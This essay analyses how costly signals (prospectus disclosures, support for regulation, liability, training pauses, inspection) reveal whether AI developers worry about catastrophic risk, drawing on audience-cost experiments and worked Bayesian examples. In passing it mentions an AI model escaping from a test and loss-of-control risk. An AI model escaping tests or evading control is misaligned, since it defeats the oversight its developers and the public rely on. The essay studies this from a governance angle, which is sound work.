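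Factual statements in a prospectus deserve more trust than general warnings about risk. Anthropic could be sued if its description of who holds its votes were wrong, or if its November statement that it had met its threshold for automated research were wrong. Investors have won the right to sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened. An AI company that wrote that its models "could" escape from a test, after one had done so, would be taking a legal risk. Observers trying to infer a developer's beliefs should give more weight to such dated admissions than to the word "existential".

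### Asking for regulation

A company can also support laws that would let the government inspect or stop it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to airplanes and calls for qualified third parties to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Anthropic promised substantial money for its proposals on testing and job losses, which Amodei described as first steps "to signal our seriousness".

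In his November essay, Amodei added that a federal law should mostly leave states free to go further, and that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, usually a critic of Anthropic's strategy, strongly agreed with both points. A company that wanted regulation only for its own protection would probably have asked for a federal law that overrode state laws and protected companies that complied from lawsuits.

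The industry was less willing to accept regulation in earlier years. In 2022, OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Time magazine revealed this the following year, when Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks that was stricter than SB 53. Anthropic first asked legislators to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

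Amodei says he had mixed feelings about SB 1047 because rules written too early can miss the real dangers. By his account, Anthropic learned from its own safety policy that low-value requirements can take up 95% of compliance effort. He now wants the government to be able to act before harm occurs, because he thinks the risks have become clear. His position is consistent, but Anthropic was also much smaller in 2024 and would have found it harder to absorb the cost of a strict law.

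Political spending is harder to dismiss than a letter because the donor gives up money. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has helped fund Leading the Future, a network with more than $100 million that opposes strict state rules. Brockman's donations are his own, so they are weaker evidence about OpenAI than a company donation would be. Official lobbying reports list total spending and the bills involved but not which side the company took, so they are of limited use.

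### Which rules would hurt the sponsor

The usual objection to treating support for regulation as a sign of concern about catastrophic risk is that large companies like regulation because it hurts small ones more. If testing cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its July 2026 annualized revenue, while a rival with $500 million in revenue would pay 10%. Even without any concern about catastrophic risk, Anthropic would support that rule if it expected to win more than $50 million of business from struggling competitors. Rules that apply only above a threshold of computing power exempt most start-ups, but they could still cover a company trying to reach the frontier.

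Giving the government power to block releases could cost Anthropic far more than testing. If Anthropic saw a 10% chance each year that the government would delay one of its models, at a cost of $6 billion, the average cost would be $600 million a year, twelve times that of the testing. The leading company would usually be the first to submit a model that alarmed the government, so it would face a higher risk of delay than its rivals. Amodei's support for this power is therefore better evidence of worry than his support for testing.

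Even so, endorsing a law costs much less than obeying it. If Anthropic's endorsement raises the bill's chance of passing from 10% to 12%, the endorsement has an expected cost of 2% of $650 million, or $13 million. A company that isn't worried about catastrophic risk might pay that to please recruits.

A leading company would also lose more from some limits on AI progress than from others. A six-week wait for every company would leave it in front, but a freeze at today's level of capability would eventually let rivals catch up. Amodei proposes a speed limit and calls stopping undesirable. His reasons may be good, but a leading company that wasn't worried about catastrophe would also prefer the speed limit.

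Accepting liability can be a sign that a developer is less worried about catastrophe, rather than more. Careful drivers agree to pay the first $2,000 of repair costs because they don't expect to crash. Suppose a law made developers pay $10 billion for any AI disaster they caused, however careful they had been. A developer that put the chance of causing one at 20% would expect to pay $2 billion, while one that put it at 1% would expect to pay $100 million. Supporting the law would therefore cost the unworried developer less. A worried developer might still support it to restrain reckless rivals, so an observer couldn't tell from support alone whether a developer was worried. Amodei favors a milder rule, in which companies pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. A developer that trusts its own procedures would expect to pay little under that rule, even if it thought its rivals were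 likely to cause a catastrophe.

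## How observers respond to costly signals and how they should combine them

A developer that welcomes strict liability may be less worried about catastrophic risk than one that doesn't, and an observer who overlooks this could rank the two in the wrong order. A signal's effect therefore depends on how people interpret it as well as on its cost. Most experiments on how people interpret costly signals come from international relations, where researchers have studied whether people believe a country's threat to fight.

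### Experiments on threats and promises

Tying hands works only if someone will punish a leader for breaking a promise or failing to carry out a threat. Political scientists call punishment by the public at home a domestic audience cost. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) used survey experiments to compare reactions to leaders who made a threat and backed down with reactions to leaders who stayed out of the crisis. The public punished empty threats under a wide range of conditions, and more severely when the leader had escalated further. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States* (Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues, 2024) reports an audience-cost experiment and three others run in seven democracies, including Brazil, India and Nigeria. The results mostly held across countries.

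A threat works as a signal only if the country receiving it also expects the leader who made it to be punished for backing down. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested this on 1,404 Americans. Participants read about a country that wanted the United States to remove a military base from a neighboring state. Its leader threatened to remove the base by force in some versions and made no threat in others. The threat raised the share of participants who expected an attack by about 22 percentage points if the country was a democracy and 24 if it was a dictatorship.

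Participants then learned that the country had not attacked. They were 28.6 points less likely to think its people approved of the leader if the leader had made an empty threat. This drop was also about the same for democracies and dictatorships, although a dictator's subjects can't vote the dictator out. Participants may have assumed that public disapproval matters without considering what the public could do about it, or they may have been right that dictators also fear public anger.

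People seem to have more trouble learning from sunk costs. In the experiments in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016), people who were more determined to fight were more likely to pay a sunk cost, as the theory predicts. But observers who saw the payment didn't find the threat any more credible, even though the payment was evidence of determination.

*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a more encouraging result from members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Tied hands and sunk costs both made these politicians, and the public, see a country as more resolved. However, the politicians varied a good deal in how credible they found the signals, and this variation was related to their general attitudes to foreign policy rather than their political or military experience.

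The size of the cost may explain part of the disagreement about sunk costs. In the later paper that set out the four signaling mechanisms, Quek compared free, cheap and expensive signals of each kind. With sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, a cheap signal was no more credible than a free one, but an expensive signal was much more credible. Only signals with reducible costs, which the sender can earn back by acting as promised, became more credible with each increase in cost.

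Receivers can also give a costly signal too much credit. In *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) had people make promises that took more or less effort to send. Recipients trusted the laborious promises more often, though the people who sent them were not significantly more trustworthy. Yet when Bradley asked recipients directly, they didn't say that laborious promises were more reliable.

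### What carries over to companies

The percentages from these experiments shouldn't be applied to AI companies. The experiments measure how strangers judge an imaginary government in a short story. People who assess AI developers often know the companies, have years to think, and may have money or a career at stake. Also, a voter who expects an attack is judging what a country will do, while someone assessing an AI developer wants to know what it believes.

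The kinds of mistake probably do carry over, because they concern how people reason about costs. If observers find small sacrifices no more convincing than statements alone, they may ignore a two-week delay even when an unworried company would not have accepted it. A company that wants to look worried would then do better to make one large, visible sacrifice than ten small ones. Bradley's result suggests that recruits could trust a company because its safety report is 200 pages long, even if they would deny that length proves anything.

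The Knesset result is a reason to be wary of relying on experts. A safety researcher and someone who favors faster AI development may be equally well informed about a training pause and still disagree about whether it was sincere.

Audience costs apply less well to AI developers. A leader who backs down disappoints a public that wanted the country to look strong, but a developer that drops a promise to pause may please its shareholders. Companies may also think about costs differently from governments, according to the CSET brief on costly signals. To test directly whether cost affects how observers interpret a signal, researchers could show people the same announcement of a safety delay, tell some of them that it cost the company nothing and others that it cost $600 million or $6 billion, and ask how worried they think the company's leaders are.

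### Why good intentions are harder to signal than resolve

Most of the experiments concern resolve, but a developer that says it takes catastrophe seriously is closer to a state trying to reassure its neighbors. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that reassurance is systematically harder than signaling resolve, largely because of who bears the cost of the signal.

A state that really will fight can stake as much of its reputation on a threat as it likes, because it doesn't expect to back down and suffer the penalty. States that want to show peaceful intentions usually have to give something up, for example by cutting their armies, passing up easy conquests, or buying defensive weapons when offensive ones work better. Each of these leaves even a peaceful state more exposed to its enemies. Peaceful states therefore send weak signals, which are easy to copy for states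 that only pretend to be peaceful.

A training pause exposes a developer to its rivals in much the same way. Suppose a pause costs $1 billion a month and being thought worried is worth $3 billion. An unworried developer would pause for up to three months to earn that reward. A worried developer might also value the added safety at $200 million a month. Its net cost would then be $800 million a month, so it would pause for up to 3.75 months. Only a pause of between 3 and 3.75 months would therefore show observers which kind of developer they are dealing with.

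The result reverses if the worried developer thinks its pause would help a careless rival. Suppose it expects each month of pausing to do $200 million of harm on top of the $1 billion. It would end its pause after two and a half months, while the unworried developer would pause for three. An observer who took the longer pause as a sign of greater worry would be wrong.

Accepting inspection is probably the nearest thing a truthful developer has to a resolved state's free threat, though it risks leaking secrets to competitors.

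Yoder also points out that a state's motive is often ambiguous. China's claims in the South China Sea could be about fish and minerals, national identity, or control of shipping routes, and the United States cares much more about the last. China therefore has a reason to claim a motive the United States can tolerate. States are more candid about their priorities when they are bargaining, because they want concessions on the issues they value most. An AI developer, like a state offering reassurance, is tempted to claim a more acceptable motive. It can attribute a delay to catastrophic risk when the real reason was a lawsuit, or describe a dangerous release as a service to cancer research.

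A lack of cooperation can also mislead observers. A rising state that likes the existing order may leave a stronger state to maintain it. In the late nineteenth century, for example, the United States relied on Britain to do this while keeping its own tariffs high. Similarly, a small developer that greatly fears catastrophe might do little safety research because it expects to use what larger companies publish.

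One remedy Yoder discusses is for the declining state to take some precautions against a rising state, however friendly the rising state seems. This reduces the benefit of pretending to be friendly. Similarly, a government could inspect every frontier developer equally closely, so that a company couldn't get lighter treatment by seeming worried about catastrophic risk.

### When the prize is larger than the signal

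Liam Patell and Oliver Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* contains a formal model of an extreme case. State A will soon have AI powerful enough to crush State B. A restrained State A would gain nothing by doing so, while an aggressive one would. State B can't tell which it faces, and must decide now whether to attack first. The model uses four quantities:

- **m** is the cost of State A's signal.
- **c** is what a preventive war would cost each side.
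- **V_D** is what an aggressive State A would gain by crushing State B.
- **V_B** is what State B would lose, which is more than c.

Suppose the war would cost State A $20 billion (c), and an aggressive State A values its conquest at $100 billion (V_D). If the signal is a sunk cost, a restrained State A would pay up to $20 billion to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to $120 billion, because it would avoid the same war and then make its conquest. Any price high enough to deter the aggressive state from signaling would also deter the restrained one, so sunk costs can't separate them. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

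Tying hands can keep State B safe. If State A would face a penalty of at least V_D for breaking its promise, even an aggressive State A would keep it. But both types would then make and keep the promise, so State B still couldn't tell which it faces. State B can tell them apart only if two conditions hold. An aggressive State A must prefer war now to having overwhelming power and not using it, perhaps because it fears that State B will catch up. The penalty must also be at least V_D + c, which is $120 billion here.

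Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, in which the gains from future power dwarf any cost that a sender can accept today. It affects companies when the reward for seeming worried is permission to continue. Suppose a government will stop any developer it thinks reckless, and finishing a very powerful AI safely would be worth $1 trillion. A developer that puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% values permission at about $990 billion, and one that puts it at 20% values it at $800 billion at most. The unworried developer would therefore spend more to look worried, so giving away money is a poor signal here. A delay could still work because it also makes the AI safer, but only if the worried developer values that extra safety at more than the $190 billion difference.

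The other difficulty is the type shift problem, since people who gain power may come to want more from it. Let p be the chance that a restrained State A turns aggressive before it has the AI. If State B expects an aggressive State A to attack, waiting has an expected cost of p · V_B. It should therefore hold off only if

p ≤ c / V_B

If being crushed would cost State B $200 billion, State B can tolerate a 10% chance that State A will change. If the cost would be $1 trillion, State B can tolerate only a 2% chance, even if it is certain that State A is restrained today.

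The formula assumes that the promise wouldn't restrain State A once it turned aggressive. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the model, where a large enough penalty makes an aggressive state keep its promise. Tying hands thus has an advantage over signals that only reveal what today's leaders think, because a large enough penalty also restrains their successors.

A regulator could use the same formula. Suppose restricting a careful company would waste $5 billion and a reckless release would cost society $100 billion. The regulator should then leave the company alone only if the chance that it has turned reckless is at most 5%. If that chance grows by 3% each year, it passes 5% within two years, so even a company that had proved beyond doubt that it was worried about the risk would have to prove it again by then.

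### Adding up several signals

Observers usually have more than one signal and can combine them. They start with the odds that a developer is worried. For each action the developer takes, they multiply those odds by how many times more likely a worried developer is to take it than an unworried one.

Suppose a developer is equally likely to be worried or unworried about catastrophic risk, and that 60% of worried developers would delay a model, compared with 30% of unworried ones. A delay is twice as likely from a worried developer, so it raises the odds that the developer is worried to 2 to 1, or 67%. The developer then invites inspectors in, which is also twice as likely if it is worried. If the two actions are independent among developers of the same type, so that those that delay are as likely to invite inspectors as those that don't, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%.

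Now suppose the second action is moving engineers to safety work, and that a chip shortage could explain both actions, because it delays the training run and leaves the engineers with little else to do. If every company that delays also moves its engineers, the move adds no information and the figure stays at 67%. If 90% of worried companies and 85% of unworried ones would move them after a delay, the figure rises only to 68%.

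Observers usually don't know whether a rival explanation is true. Suppose every developer, worried or not, has a 20% chance of a shortage that makes it take every action on the observer's list. Without a shortage, worried developers take each action 60% of the time and unworried ones 30%, and each action is independent of the others.

| Signals seen | Chance it is worried if there is no shortage | Chance it is worried if there may be a shortage |
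|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 61% |
| 2 | 80% | 64% |
| 3 | 89% | 63% |
| 4 | 94% | 60% |

After the second signal, more signals make the observer slightly less confident that the developer is worried. An unworried developer without a shortage would take all four actions less than 1% of the time, so if an unworried developer has taken them all, a shortage is almost certainly the reason. When many actions share a rival explanation, they are partly evidence for that explanation. An auditor who ruled out the shortage would raise the observer's confidence from 60% to 94%, far more than a fifth action of the same kind could.

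Signals can also conflict, as the CSET brief noted. Using the earlier guesses of 60% and 80%, dropping a promise to pause multiplies the odds by 0.75. If an independent delay doubles the odds, the two signals together move even odds to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%.

Observers should give older signals less weight because a developer's beliefs can change. If a developer has a 10% chance each year of switching from worried to unworried or back, an observer who put the probability that the developer was worried at 67% should lower it to about 59% after three years without news.

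### Starting from distrust

An observer who distrusts AI companies can treat a signal as strong evidence and still doubt that the developer is worried. The table shows the effect of independent signals that each double the odds.

| Chance it is worried before any signal | After one signal | After two signals |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 31% |
| 25% | 40% | 57% |
| 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 80% | 89% | 94% |

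Someone who initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer is worried needs four such signals before thinking it more likely than not. This person gives each signal the same weight as everyone else, so needing four reflects a low starting estimate rather than stubbornness. With enough independent signals, the sceptic and the admirer would reach similar estimates.

Distrust does more damage when it changes how people interpret the signal itself. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim, 2022), a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, found that people took a foreign country's mobilization of a small part of its army as credible evidence of hostility, but didn't regard the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. If outsiders judge AI developers the same way, they could give one broken promise more weight than several expensive delays.

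*The Price of Peace*, a study of American reactions to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, found that costly signals could increase disagreement. The people who became more trusting were mostly those who had needed the least reassurance. Suppose an admirer of an AI developer starts out 70% confident that the company is worried about catastrophic risk, and a critic starts out 30% confident. The admirer thinks a worried company is three times as likely as an unworried one to adopt each safety measure, while the critic thinks it is only 1.1 times as likely. After two measures, the admirer is 95% confident and the critic 34%. The gap grows from 40 percentage points to 61, even though both saw the same evidence and accurately multiplied their odds by their own ratios.

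Observers who disagree about a costly signal could find out where they disagree by writing down, before the next announcement, how likely a worried developer and an unworried one would each be to make it. If a critic puts the ratio of the first probability to the second low because they suspect a chip shortage, records of chip use might settle the argument. If the critic would give the same ratio whatever the records showed, another costly signal from the developer is unlikely to help.
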